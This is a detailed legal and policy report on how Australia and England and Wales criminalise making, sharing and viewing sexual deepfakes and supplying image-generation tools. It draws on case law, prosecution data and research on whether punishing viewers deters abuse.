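Australian federal law punishes people who send or post synthetic intimate images of adults without consent. The maximum is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made the image. Making a fake without showing it to anyone can be punished only under state law, and at least three states have made it a crime. Neither federal law nor those three states punish people who only keep or watch a fake of an adult. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order people to take down images they have posted and ask a court to penalise them.

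### The federal offence

Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* took effect on 3 September 2024. It makes it a crime to use a "carriage service", such as the internet or a phone network, to transmit sexual material depicting an adult while knowing that the person does not consent or being reckless about whether they do. Transmitting includes making the material available, so Australian prosecutors avoid the American argument over whether a private message counts as publication. They also don't have to prove that the sender caused or intended harm.

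Recklessness includes giving no thought to consent, so someone who forwards a fake because he finds it funny, without wondering whether the woman agreed, is guilty. An exception applies if a reasonable person would consider sending the material acceptable, given its content, the circumstances and the effect on her privacy, but the defendant must point to some evidence for this.

The law covers altered photographs, images generated entirely by software, and audio. The seven-year maximum applies if the sender was responsible for creating or altering the material, or if courts have already made at least three civil penalty orders against them for this kind of abuse. Only the date of transmission matters, so a person who made a fake in 2019 and sends it today commits the offence.

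During the Senate inquiry, many witnesses objected that the bill treated making a fake only as an aggravating factor in another offence. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted the law to recognise the harm of creating such material, even for private use. The Attorney-General's Department replied that federal laws must stay within constitutional limits and that the states typically deal with creation on its own (Gotsis 2025, *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW*, a research paper for the New South Wales Parliament).

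The department did not explain in its reply why there is no possession offence. Federal law already punishes people who access child abuse material online or keep material they obtained there. Parliament could probably have written a similar offence for people who save fakes of adults from a chat group, so the lack of one looks like a policy choice.

### Making a fake under state law

Victoria acted first, in 2022. Its offence of producing an intimate image covers both generated and altered images, but only if producing the image breaches community standards of acceptable conduct. An honest mistake about those standards is not a defence. Consent must cover how the image was produced, according to the text of the law on the legal database AustLII, so a woman who agrees to pose for a nude photograph has not agreed to an AI-generated one.

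From 2017, New South Wales had offences that punished people who "record" or distribute intimate images. Gotsis doubted that recording covered making a deepfake, and thought the distribution offence might miss images generated without altering an original. The NSW Parliament's *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* addressed both problems, and the NSW Government's *Commencement Proclamation* (2025) brought it into force on 16 February 2026.

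For generated images, the new offence requires a "simulated person". The image must either be expressly presented as a genuine depiction of a real person, or resemble her so closely that a reasonable person who knew her would think it was genuine. So an unconvincing picture could qualify if it is captioned as a real image of her. Prosecutors need approval from the state's Director of Public Prosecutions to charge anyone under 16 with making a fake.

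South Australia's law took effect on 3 November 2025, according to the South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Nation leading changes tackling the dark side of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Parliament of South Australia's *Summary Offences (Humiliating, Degrading or Invasive Depictions) Amendment Act 2025* requires the defendant to prove that the person depicted consented in writing, so prosecutors do not have to prove a lack of consent. The law also punishes people who make violent or degrading depictions that are not sexual.

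However, the South Australian creation offence excludes content that incorporates a real image. Older offences deal with altered photographs, but a speaker in the Parliament of South Australia (2025) described them as banning the distribution of such images. Someone who puts a classmate's photograph through a nudification tool and shows nobody the result may commit no offence, if a court decides that the fake still incorporates her photograph. South Korean law has the opposite gap, in that it misses content that does not incorporate a real image.

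| | Victoria | New South Wales | South Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for making a fake of an adult | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Covers generated images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers altered photographs | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only if distributed |
| Covers sexual audio | No | Yes | Yes |
| Punishes threats to make a fake | No | Yes | No |
| Punishes possession or viewing | No | No | No |

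Bailie's August 2026 comparison of the federal law and these three states also lists no possession or viewing offence. The closest equivalent in New South Wales is a court order requiring a convicted person to delete or destroy the images. Disobeying it carries up to two years in prison. More states may punish creation, as Queensland's government promised to do in *Crisafulli Government to criminalise AI ‘deepfake’ abuse* (2026).

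### Child abuse material

Australian law on sexual images of children is much broader. Under federal law, accessing child abuse material online, possessing material obtained online, and producing it for use online each carry up to 15 years in prison. New South Wales also punishes producing, distributing or possessing the material with up to 10 years in prison, even if nobody used the internet.

The federal definition covers a person, or a "representation of a person", who is or appears to be under 18, and the child need not exist. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales court upheld a man's conviction for possessing cartoons, agreeing with the magistrate that "person" included imaginary characters. A man who kept obscene cartoons of that kind at home would probably have a constitutional defence to a federal possession charge in the three US states covered by the ruling in Anderegg's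 case.

The federal law also treats data from which an image can be generated as depicting what the image would show. Ordinary picture files easily fit this description. A prosecutor might try to apply it to an image model that can produce such material, but it fits a model much less naturally.

Gotsis found no published judgment by March 2025 that applied these laws to deepfakes, but offenders had already pleaded guilty. In *Tasmanian jailed for possessing AI-generated child abuse material*, the Australian Federal Police (AFP) describe a man whose computer held hundreds of illegal files, many of them AI-generated. He was sentenced to two years in prison for possessing and accessing the material, and had to serve at least ten months. In July 2024 a Victorian man pleaded guilty to producing child abuse material and transmitting it online, according to the AFP's *Victorian man jailed for producing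 almost 800 AI-generated child abuse images*.

### The eSafety Commissioner

Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* gives victims a way to act without relying on the police. It prohibits posting an intimate image without consent, or threatening to post one, if the poster or the person shown ordinarily lives in Australia. The maximum civil penalty is 500 penalty units, which were worth A$165,000 in April 2025. The eSafety Commissioner has to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities.

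The process starts with a complaint from the person depicted or somebody acting for her. If the commissioner is satisfied that she did not consent, the commissioner can send the person who posted the image a removal notice, which normally gives him 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to have it removed. The commissioner can also issue a remedial direction setting out what he must do to avoid breaking the law again. If he ignores either, he risks a fixed fine, called an infringement notice, or a larger penalty in court.

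In the first penalty case under the Act, the remedial direction required the man to delete all intimate images he possessed or controlled of two of the people depicted. Keeping images after such a direction can therefore lead to a civil penalty, but the commissioner can give a direction only to someone who has broken the rule on posting, not to a stranger who saved a copy.

### The Rotondo case

The man was Anthony Rotondo, also known as Antonio. Between November 2022 and May 2023, he posted 12 deepfakes of six people who lived in Australia to a website for such material. He found a picture of each person online and uploaded it to a web page that generated a nude or partly nude version. The judge withheld the website's name to avoid publicising it, but the regulator, eSafety, later named it in *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* and said it had shut down.

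On 5 May 2023, after Rotondo had posted six of the images, the regulator emailed him a removal notice and a remedial direction concerning two of the people depicted. He replied that he did not live in Australia and wrote, "Get an arrest warrant if you think you are right." He then posted six more images, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. In October he came to Australia on holiday, and Queensland police arrested him on other matters. A week later he gave the regulator his login details so that its investigators could remove the images.

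In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Rotondo to pay A$343,500. Of that, A$93,500 was for the six earlier posts and A$210,000, or A$35,000 each, was for the six later ones, which drew a higher penalty because he posted them in deliberate defiance of the law. The remaining A$40,000 was for ignoring the notice and the direction. The commissioner had asked for at least A$400,000. Rotondo said he could not pay anything, and the judge accepted that he was not well off, so the government may never collect the full amount.

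The case resolved fewer legal questions than the size of the penalty suggests, because Rotondo admitted the breaches and nobody disputed what counts as an intimate image. But the judge did reject Rotondo's argument that the women first had to win a defamation claim, holding that defamation was irrelevant. The judge also rejected his argument that posting on a pornography site was less serious than posting on social media, holding that the same maximum penalty applies to both.

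The court also accepted evidence that fakes harm people even when nobody is deceived. One of the people depicted had complained that she felt violated "even though it is clearly a fake video". Getting the images removed depended heavily on chance. The judge accepted that they would probably never have come down without the cooperation of Rotondo, who cooperated only after flying into a country where police could arrest him.

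Rotondo also faced a separate criminal case over other images. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to two years in prison, which he had already served on remand, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026). A jury had convicted him of 11 counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. He had sent a Brisbane private school fakes of its current and former pupils.

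### Prosecutions and complaints

William Yeates, an Adelaide law student, was the first person prosecuted under the 2024 federal law. He was 18 when he began offending, within weeks of the law taking effect. According to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026), he distributed fakes of a teenager through several accounts on X between October 2024 and February 2025. One of them used her school graduation photograph. He had become obsessed with her and believed they were in a relationship.

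Prosecutors brought 20 federal charges and withdrew some after he pleaded guilty to others, according to Arise's *First Prosecution Of its Kind*. He admitted two counts of the aggravated offence, along with charges that included harassing her online. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years and three months but suspended the whole term on condition of good behaviour for three years. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports that the judge took into account his youth, guilty plea, mental health and good prospects of rehabilitation. He also had to pay the victim's medical expenses and give up his phone and laptop.

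New South Wales courts found 2,263 charges proven under the state's older offences between October 2017 and the end of 2024, according to Gotsis. The yearly number rose from 178 in 2018 to 461 in 2024, and about 65 percent of the total involved domestic violence. These charges cover both genuine and altered images, and all of them predate the state's creation offence.

The regulator handles many more cases than the courts. In 2023–24 it received 7,270 reports of intimate images shared without consent, a total that does not separate fakes from genuine images. It says it got 98 percent of the reported material removed. Reports from under-18s about digitally altered images doubled in 18 months, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*, and four in five reports involved the targeting of women and girls. SBS does not give the counts,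 so the doubling may have started from a low number, and some of the increase may come from more victims knowing where to complain.

Much of the regulator's recent effort concerns nudification tools. After a warning from eSafety, one company blocked Australians from three popular nudification services, and Hugging Face changed its terms for people who upload models. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant has also said her office is working with the federal government on reforms to restrict these tools.

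### The invented case in Australia

The student commits the federal offence when he posts the fake of his adult classmate in the closed group, because he makes it available to the members and knows she has not agreed. He faces up to seven years in prison because he also made the fake. He may also have committed a state offence before he posted anything. The maximum for that is three years in Victoria or New South Wales and two in South Australia. If the classmate finds out, she can complain to eSafety, which can order him to have the picture removed.

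A person commits no offence by viewing the picture or keeping it on their phone, but faces up to six years in prison for forwarding it.

If the classmate is 16 and the picture is sexually explicit, it is probably child abuse material. The definition covers people who are under 18 as well as people who look under 18, so making her look older should not help anyone who made the picture, kept it or deliberately opened it. Each of them faces up to 15 years in prison under federal law.

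## Does punishing viewers reduce the abuse?

Of the four countries, only South Korea punishes people for merely viewing synthetic intimate images of adults, and nobody appears to have measured whether the law has reduced viewing there. Supporters of viewing offences argue partly from principle and partly from the example of child sexual abuse material, which has long been illegal to possess in all four countries. But researchers know surprisingly little about whether those older offences changed behaviour.

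### Why punish viewers?

Supporters of punishing viewers first cite the harm to the woman in the picture. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told Dazed, a British magazine, that victims suffer constantly, with "each new viewing or distribution being experienced as abuse". New Lines Magazine describes a Korean doctoral student who was harmed partly by the people who viewed fakes of her. She received the fakes along with videos of men masturbating to them, and members of a Telegram group had also posted many misogynistic comments about her.

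This is harder to argue when the woman never learns that the image exists, as in the invented case. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung BT-Drs. 20/10540*, a submission on a German bill about child abuse images, Schmidt argues that possession directly violates the child's right to control sexual content about herself. On that view, her right is violated even if she never finds out. An adult has a similar interest in deciding who sees a sexual picture of her, although a fake reveals nothing true about her body.

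In a briefing on law reform, McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) recommend offences of creating, soliciting, taking, sharing and threatening to share intimate images, but do not include possession or viewing. By contrast, Queen Mary University of London's *Deepfakes and the law* argues that sexual deepfakes are part of a continuum leading to violence against women, and that possessing them should be a crime.

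Supporters also expect lower demand to reduce supply. The anti-trafficking charity International Justice Mission argues in *Falling Short* (2020) that offenders who pay for child abuse material drive the production of new material, including livestreams. The same reasoning applies when viewers pay for fakes, as did the 112 men who sent a Korean seller photographs of people they knew. It may also apply to groups where makers post fakes for approval. Hawon Jung, a journalist who wrote a book on South Korea's feminist movement, told New Lines that men share such videos to win "lad points" from their peers.

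The argument that punishing viewers reduces abuse is weaker for people who make fakes for themselves, since they need no audience. Demand for fakes also has a different effect from demand for recordings of child abuse, because supplying a new recording requires abusing a child again, while a new fake takes only a photograph and a few minutes.

A possession offence would let police seize copies from people who never made or shared anything. SWGfL, the British charity that campaigned for one, says that without it there is no legal tool for removing images at source. This is true of a copy on a group member's phone, which an English deletion order against the maker would not reach, but less true of an overseas website, because British police could not seize a foreign server even with the offence. Internet providers could block the site, but for that they mainly need an authority to confirm that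 the images are illegal.

The best practical argument for punishing viewers comes from closed groups. The maker may use an anonymous account while police can identify some of the members, but a law that punishes only making and sharing doesn't cover members who only view the images. A member who faces a charge also has a reason to tell police who runs the group.

### Objections and replies

Germany's experience shows that a possession offence can catch the wrong people. In 2021 parliament raised the minimum sentence for possessing child abuse images to a year in prison and classed the offence as a serious crime, so prosecutors could no longer drop minor cases. Three years later the government asked parliament to undo this, according to the Bundestag's *Strafmaß bei Kinderpornografie soll angepasst werden* (2024). Parents and teachers who found illegal images on teenagers' phones had become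 suspects after forwarding them to warn other parents or the school. Jörg Eisele, who made a submission on the bill, gave the examples of someone who posts a screenshot in a WhatsApp group as a warning and someone who receives a file without deliberately saving it.

Germany's parliament dropped the one-year minimum sentence in June 2024 by passing the *Gesetz zur Anpassung der Mindeststrafen des § 184b* (2024). The bill proposed minimums of three months for possession and six months for distribution. Germany kept the offence and its higher maximum sentences but gave prosecutors back their discretion. South Korean prosecutors already have that discretion over sexual fakes of adults, because the offence has no minimum sentence and they can suspend an indictment. But viewing child and youth material in South Korea still carries a one-year minimum.

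People who come across a fake by accident have a defence wherever prosecutors must prove knowledge, as in South Korea. Knowledge can be difficult to prove. Browsers automatically store copies of what they display, so a cached file does not show that anybody chose to keep it. Horsman (2017) wrote a master's thesis on how hard it is to apply the English test of possession to digital evidence. If the fake depicts an adult, prosecutors must also show what the viewer knew about that person's consent. Payments, messages and repeated visits would be much stronger evidence than a single stored file.

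Police would usually have to search a phone to find evidence of viewing. A phone also contains its owner's messages, photographs and location history, so searching it may be more intrusive than a few seconds of viewing justifies. A legislature could require a judge's approval before police search a device for evidence of viewing alone. Korean police have mostly found viewers while investigating sellers, when they already had other grounds for a search.

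Teenagers are a difficult case because they make up most of South Korea's deepfake suspects. The German government argued that teenagers who possess illegal images usually act out of naivety, curiosity or a wish to impress, not for sexual arousal. A boy could have a criminal record for years because he opened a picture in a class chat. But girls in their teens or younger made up just over a third of the victims who sought help from South Korea's national support centre in 2024, according to New Lines. Exempting teenagers altogether would leave those girls with less protection against their own classmates. Courts can instead send young offenders to education programmes such as those of Aha!, a Seoul organisation that says its courses reduce reoffending.

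Police time is also limited. The SPD-Fraktion, the parliamentary group of Germany's Social Democrats, wanted investigators to concentrate on real sex offenders instead of people who had passed on a warning. In Britain, better technology and stronger laws brought more online child abuse offences to light and sharply increased demand on investigators and child protection services, according to the Police Foundation's *Turning the tide* (2022). Far more people view adult fakes. Supporters can reply that police could use the offence only against members of closed groups. But if police rarely charge viewers, the offence deters ordinary viewers less.

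Criminalizing viewing may also discourage witnesses from coming forward. A pupil who opens a fake of a friend and wants to warn her would have to admit to having seen it. Lawmakers could address this by adding a defence, like those that protect some people in Britain and the United States who promptly get rid of other illegal images, but it would help only if teenagers knew about it.

The most basic objection to punishing viewers is that the state has no business punishing private thought, which is why American courts protect the right to keep obscene films at home. The usual reply is that imagining a colleague naked is not a crime, and that the law applies only when there is a picture of a real woman who has not agreed to it. This reply is weaker for images of invented people, because they depict nobody whose rights the viewer could violate.

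### What research on child abuse images shows

*Criminal justice responses to child sexual abuse material offending* (Eggins, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2021) found no rigorous study up to 2018 that tested whether making possession a crime changed behaviour. The review screened 20,820 records and found only eight evaluations with a suitable comparison group. Six concerned police work, such as training, task forces and detection software. The other two examined how expert profiles affect judgments of guilt and whether prosecutors with a budget for experts bring more cases. None measured reoffending. The reviewers excluded some documents that were not in English, so they may have missed relevant work, for example from Japan, which did not ban possession until 2014.

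Some advocates believe that possession offences prevent physical abuse. The IWF says that viewing AI-generated abuse imagery can make a person more likely to go on to abuse a child. *Legal revision of "child pornography" (§184b German Criminal Code)*, a German review, reports that studies have not shown a direct effect, but does not rule one out. It cites an analysis of 4,464 online sex offenders, of whom one in eight had a known contact offence. In the studies that also used offenders' own reports, the figure was 55 percent. These figures describe people the authorities had already identified, and they do not show that viewing caused the contact offences.

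The evidence on technical barriers and warnings is better. Chad Steel, of George Mason University, found that web searches for child abuse material fell by 67 percent in a year after Google and Microsoft began blocking them. According to The Independent, he warned that people were still using unfiltered search engines in countries with laxer rules, so some of the searches probably moved there.

Ó Ciardha, Quayle and colleagues (2026) studied the warning that Google shows to people who search for this material. A revised version, which emphasised the repercussions and offered help, reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points. This suggests that reminding people of the consequences as they search deters some of them. The study does not show how many would search if possession were legal.

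A law can also deter only people who know about it. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, a small study of men whom police had caught in Britain, most had never seen a deterrence message, and some had ignored those they saw. The risk of arrest was also low. In 2015, police in Britain arrested about 4,500 of the estimated 100,000 people involved, according to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Deterring online child sexual abuse and exploitation*. The foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, concluded that arrests could not be the only solution and began a campaign aimed at people whom police had not caught.

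### How many people watch, and do they know the law?

The best recent figure still comes from a survey Hedrih describes, in which 18 percent of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States said they had deliberately viewed such images. None of those countries generally punishes people for viewing synthetic sexual images of adults, so the survey cannot show the effect of doing so.

Most of those viewers said they were curious. I suspect many of them would be easier to deter than people with a grudge or a strong sexual interest, because they would give up less by not looking. No study seems to have tested this.

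The 18 percent is higher than older estimates for child abuse material, which Eggins and colleagues put at 1.7 to 4.2 percent, but the law may not explain the difference. Most people find sexual images of children abhorrent whether or not possession is illegal, and the surveys asked different questions of different people.

Public attitudes to fakes of adults are less settled. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites surveys in which people overwhelmingly condemned making and sharing intimate images without consent, but some were more lenient about watching them. Criminalizing viewing could gradually change that attitude, though police may find it hard to enforce a law against something many people consider harmless.

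People also know less about the law on synthetic images than on real ones. *Public Perceptions of Child Pornography and Child Pornography Consumers* describes research that found Australians were well aware that possessing child abuse images was illegal, but few knew that the law also covered virtual ones. The study predates today's image generators, so awareness may have grown.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation's counts show

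Possession of realistic AI child abuse images was already a crime in Britain throughout the period the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has counted them, but the offence has not been enough to contain the material. Reports containing it rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, and videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

The trend in still images is more uneven. The foundation counted 15,036 images and videos over the two years, 8,029 of them in 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all still images. It counted only 4,586 still images in 2025, so the number seems to have fallen by about a third. Pandey reports 6,310 for the first half of 2026, a monthly rate almost three times that of 2025.

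Changes in technology and in where analysts looked probably explain swings of that size better than any change in deterrence. The IWF links the growth in video to the release of open-source video models in 2025. The images also come from all over the world, including countries where they are legal. The IWF notes that some EU member states have not banned AI-generated abuse imagery.

Reports from victims have also risen. British children made 420 reports of sexual images they believed someone had faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Not all of these images were AI-made, and some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the reporting service.

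These counts are good evidence that a possession offence does not stop abusive images from multiplying when the tools become cheap and easy to use. They do not rule out an effect, because there might have been even more images without the offence. They also measure what people make and post, while a viewing offence applies to people who view the images.

### What happened when America acted against sharing

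Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro provide the closest thing to a controlled test for fakes of adults. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down. They tracked weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each section devoted to fakes with a combination of other pornography sections on the same site, weighted to match the fakes section's earlier activity. They estimated the effect from the gap that opened afterwards.

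Posting increased, with one forum's deepfake section receiving 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted and a request board on 4chan receiving about 3,300 more. A third site had more posts in its AI section but no significant change in its sections for fakes and celebrities. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86 percent asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals.

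The researchers could not separate the effect of the law from that of the shutdown, and the increase on the first forum began in March, before the House vote. They also did not measure viewing. Still, their results suggest that users moved to other sites instead of stopping, at least before anyone had been convicted under the Act.

This gives supporters of a viewing offence some encouragement. A site can quickly move to another country, but most of its viewers remain within reach of their own police. Opponents can reply that police would have to find those viewers one at a time, with little help from the site.

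### What a real test would need

South Korea's crime figures cannot show whether punishing viewers reduces the abuse, because the 2024 amendment changed the rules for makers and viewers on the same day. A survey of Koreans could also mislead, because people have a reason to lie about viewing once it is a crime. The share who admit it could drop even if nobody stopped.

Web traffic records would be more reliable. Researchers could compare visits to known deepfake sites from South Korea with visits from a similar country, before and after October 2024, and use visits to ordinary pornography sites to control for general changes in habits. They would have to allow for Koreans who hide their location with a virtual private network, and the records would not cover Telegram, where much of the abuse takes place.

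The country's earlier law allows another comparison, because from May 2020 until October 2024 it was a crime to watch illegally filmed footage of an adult but not to watch a fake. If the offence deters viewers, interest in the footage should have fallen relative to interest in fakes during those years. Better AI tools would also have produced this pattern, even if the law deterred no one.

England could provide a cleaner test if Parliament added a possession offence, since sharing and creating fakes are already crimes there and only the law on possession would change. Experiments can answer smaller questions. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* describes a study in which 474 young men tried to enter a decoy pornography site and researchers randomly assigned them to see one of several warnings or none. A similar trial could test whether telling people that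 watching a fake is a crime makes them turn back, and whether the warning works better in South Korea, where watching one is a crime.

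## When is making or supplying an image model a crime?

Police find only a small share of the people who watch fakes, but many of those who make them rely on a much smaller number of tools. Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for generating synthetic intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for creating a fake. Prosecutors don't have to show that anybody used the tool. The offence clearly covers a website that alters uploaded photographs of women to make them appear undressed. It is much less clear when the offence covers a general image model that some people misuse, and no court appears to have ruled on that.

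### What prosecutors must prove

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66I. It punishes anyone who makes or adapts a "thing", or who supplies or offers one to others, "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Possessing or using the thing is not an offence under this section. The student in the invented case, who downloads a model and a fine-tune, therefore commits the offence of creating a fake but not the section 66I offence. If he had trained his own fine-tune on photographs of his classmate to make nudes of her, he could face three years in prison for making the fine-tune and six months for creating the image.

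A "thing" can be software, data or a service, so the term should cover a model's weights, a small add-on file, a website or a bot in a messaging app. Supplying it for free also counts.

A "generator" is a thing for creating such images or for "facilitating" their creation, and the definition does not mention consent. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), which explained the clause when the ministers tabled it, confirms that this was deliberate. It states that the offence would capture all intimate image generators, whether or not people use them for consensual images. A service that makes fake nudes only of performers who have agreed is still a generator, and its operator would have to rely on a defence.

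The images must be "of a person", which has the same meaning here as in the offence of creating a fake. A tool that can only produce images of invented adults therefore seems to fall outside the section. But few tools are this limited, since a model that can draw a convincing nude can often be combined with a file that lets it reproduce a real woman's face.

The hardest element to predict is "for use as". A person makes or supplies a thing for that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. A jury could look at a tool's name, advertising, sample pictures and default settings. It could also consider a notice saying "for entertainment only", but the notice would probably carry little weight on a site that sells credits for undressing photographs.

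The offence does not depend on the defendant's own state of mind. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, calls it a strict liability offence. According to the memorandum, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered the thing, and that a reasonable person would consider it meant for this use. A developer can therefore be guilty even if he sincerely thought of his product as a photo editor.

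Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who signed the letter with Lord Hanson, had criticised such offences earlier in the bill's passage. Opposing a proposed crime of gang graffiti, she said that "the criminal law does not like strict liability offences" because people could commit them by accident (Parallel Parliament, *All 20 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*). The reasonable person test reduces that danger, because a tool that looks innocent to everyone else will not make its developer a criminal. But it does not protect a developer who carelessly fails to notice what everyone else could see.

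### "All reasonable steps"

A defendant has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the thing to create fakes without consent. The Home Office argues that this reverse burden of proof is fair because the defendant knows what precautions he took, and that requiring prosecutors to disprove the defence would make the offence much harder to enforce.

Defendants may challenge that arrangement. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, the House of Lords indicated that a court could read the word "prove" as requiring a defendant only to raise enough evidence for the court to consider the issue, which prosecutors would then have to disprove. A court could read section 66I the same way, though the Home Office's point about who holds the evidence is a reasonable argument against doing so.

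The Act does not list any steps. For the service that works with performers, they would presumably include checking each performer's identity and getting her agreement before accepting a photograph. The word "all" makes the defence hard to meet, because a prosecutor needs to identify only one reasonable precaution that the company skipped. The government also relied on this defence when it argued that the offence's effect on businesses was proportionate, which gives defence lawyers an argument against reading it so strictly that nobody could meet it.

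The Act also gives defences to people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, to members of the intelligence services, and to people working for or assisting the communications regulator, Ofcom, in its online safety work. It has no specific defence for academics or for companies that test their own models, although a separate "technology testing defence" will let ministers authorise selected organisations to do some of this work.

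### General-purpose models

Before tabling the clause, ministers said it would not cover general-purpose AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026), Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords on 14 January 2026 that the ban would not include tools "not designed solely or principally" to generate non-consensual images. In the same debate, the government also said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use".

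The clause that ministers tabled on 23 February omits the words "solely or principally" and drops the link with non-consensual images, except in the defence. A tool with many legitimate functions and one undressing feature would probably fall outside Baroness Lloyd's description, because undressing people is not its main purpose. Under the enacted wording, a prosecutor could argue that the company supplied the feature for use as a generator, whatever else the product does. Since a "thing" includes a program or a service, the argument may depend on whether the jury should consider the feature or the whole product.

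Her statement may not help a company much in court. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1993), English judges can consult a minister's statement in Parliament when a statute is ambiguous, but the statement must be clear and must normally come from the minister promoting the bill. Baroness Lloyd was speaking in another debate, about a clause that did not yet exist. The February letter is closer to the enacted text, and it lists "AI models" among the things the offence will cover, without distinguishing general models from specialised ones.

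The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, gives chief police officers guidance on sections 66I to 66L and describes the offences as covering nudification tools. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can influence which cases police pursue but cannot narrow the offence or protect a developer whom prosecutors decide to charge.

A general model is probably outside the offence if its publisher presents it as a tool for ordinary pictures and it has no feature aimed at undressing people. Misuse by some users should not be enough, just as a reasonable person would not say that a camera maker supplies cameras for voyeurism because some buyers use them that way. The publisher's position is weaker if it advertises the model as "uncensored", promotes it with nude likenesses of celebrities, or learns that most of its users make fakes and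 changes nothing.

### Directors, hosts and companies abroad

Under section 66L, if a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is guilty too. Connivance roughly means knowing what is going on and letting it continue. The section does not cover directors who simply failed to supervise, whereas Britain's health and safety law also punishes directors for neglect. The company's liability is strict, but the director's is not, because consent and connivance both require knowledge.

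The rule extends to partnerships and unincorporated associations. A volunteer group that releases an open-weight model without setting up a company could therefore expose the people who manage it to criminal liability. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months in prison under section 66I also becomes subject to the notification rules for sex offenders.

Section 66K contains the hosting exemption. An internet service that stores a file for a user who is not under its control does not commit the offence if, when the user provided the file, the service did not know that the file was or contained a generator. Once the service knows, it must promptly remove the file or block access to it. Internet access providers and temporary caches have their own exemptions. The definition of an internet service provider is broad enough to include a model repository.

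Courts have yet to settle several questions about the exemption. A repository's operator may know that a file exists and what its description says, but disagree that it legally counts as a generator, and it is unclear whether that amounts to knowledge. English courts often treat someone who deliberately avoids finding out as knowing, which could matter if a site ignores thousands of files with explicit names. The exemption also covers storing information, but some sites do more, such as letting visitors run an uploaded model on the site's computers. A prosecutor could argue that such a site is supplying a service itself.

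The offence applies in England and Wales, but it also covers acts outside the United Kingdom by UK nationals and by bodies formed under the law of any part of the UK. A British company therefore can't avoid it by moving its developers overseas. Scotland is in the UK but outside England and Wales, so a developer who works only there may not be caught unless a court decides that he supplied someone in England. The same question arises when an English user downloads a foreign company's app. Even if the courts decide that supply takes place in England, police would still have to get the people responsible into an English court.

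### Generators of child sexual abuse material

The offence covering tools for making AI child sexual abuse material was proposed earlier but has been slower to take effect. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced it in February 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *New laws to crack down on AI-generated child sex abuse materials*). The government said the UK would be the first country to make it illegal to possess, create or distribute such tools.

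Parliament passed it as section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act. In late August, the government's online text still marked section 46A as not in force. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026), a law firm's guide, says the whole *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes effect on 29 June 2026, but under the Act most provisions start only when ministers appoint a day.

The offence covers making or adapting a thing for use in creating child abuse images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The images include realistic ones and the drawings and cartoons that British law prohibits. The table compares the offence with section 66I, using the text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

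| | Section 66I: images of adults | Section 46A: images of children |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing the tool | No offence | Offence |
| Test of purpose | What a reasonable person would consider | Made or adapted "for use" in creating the images |
| Defence of all reasonable steps | Yes | No |
| Defence of not knowing what the tool was | No | Yes, for possessing, supplying or offering |
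| Defence for an unrequested tool not kept too long | Not needed | Yes, for possession |
| Hosting exemption | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Where it applies | England and Wales | Whole UK, through parallel provisions |

To use the defence of not knowing, a defendant must prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was. The defence isn't available to anyone who made or adapted the tool, presumably because such a person would usually know its purpose. Taking reasonable steps is not a defence, and it is hard to see what steps could make a model built for this purpose acceptable.

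The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. Some offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of one child, and sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. The images these models produce were already illegal, but the factsheet says the models themselves were not.

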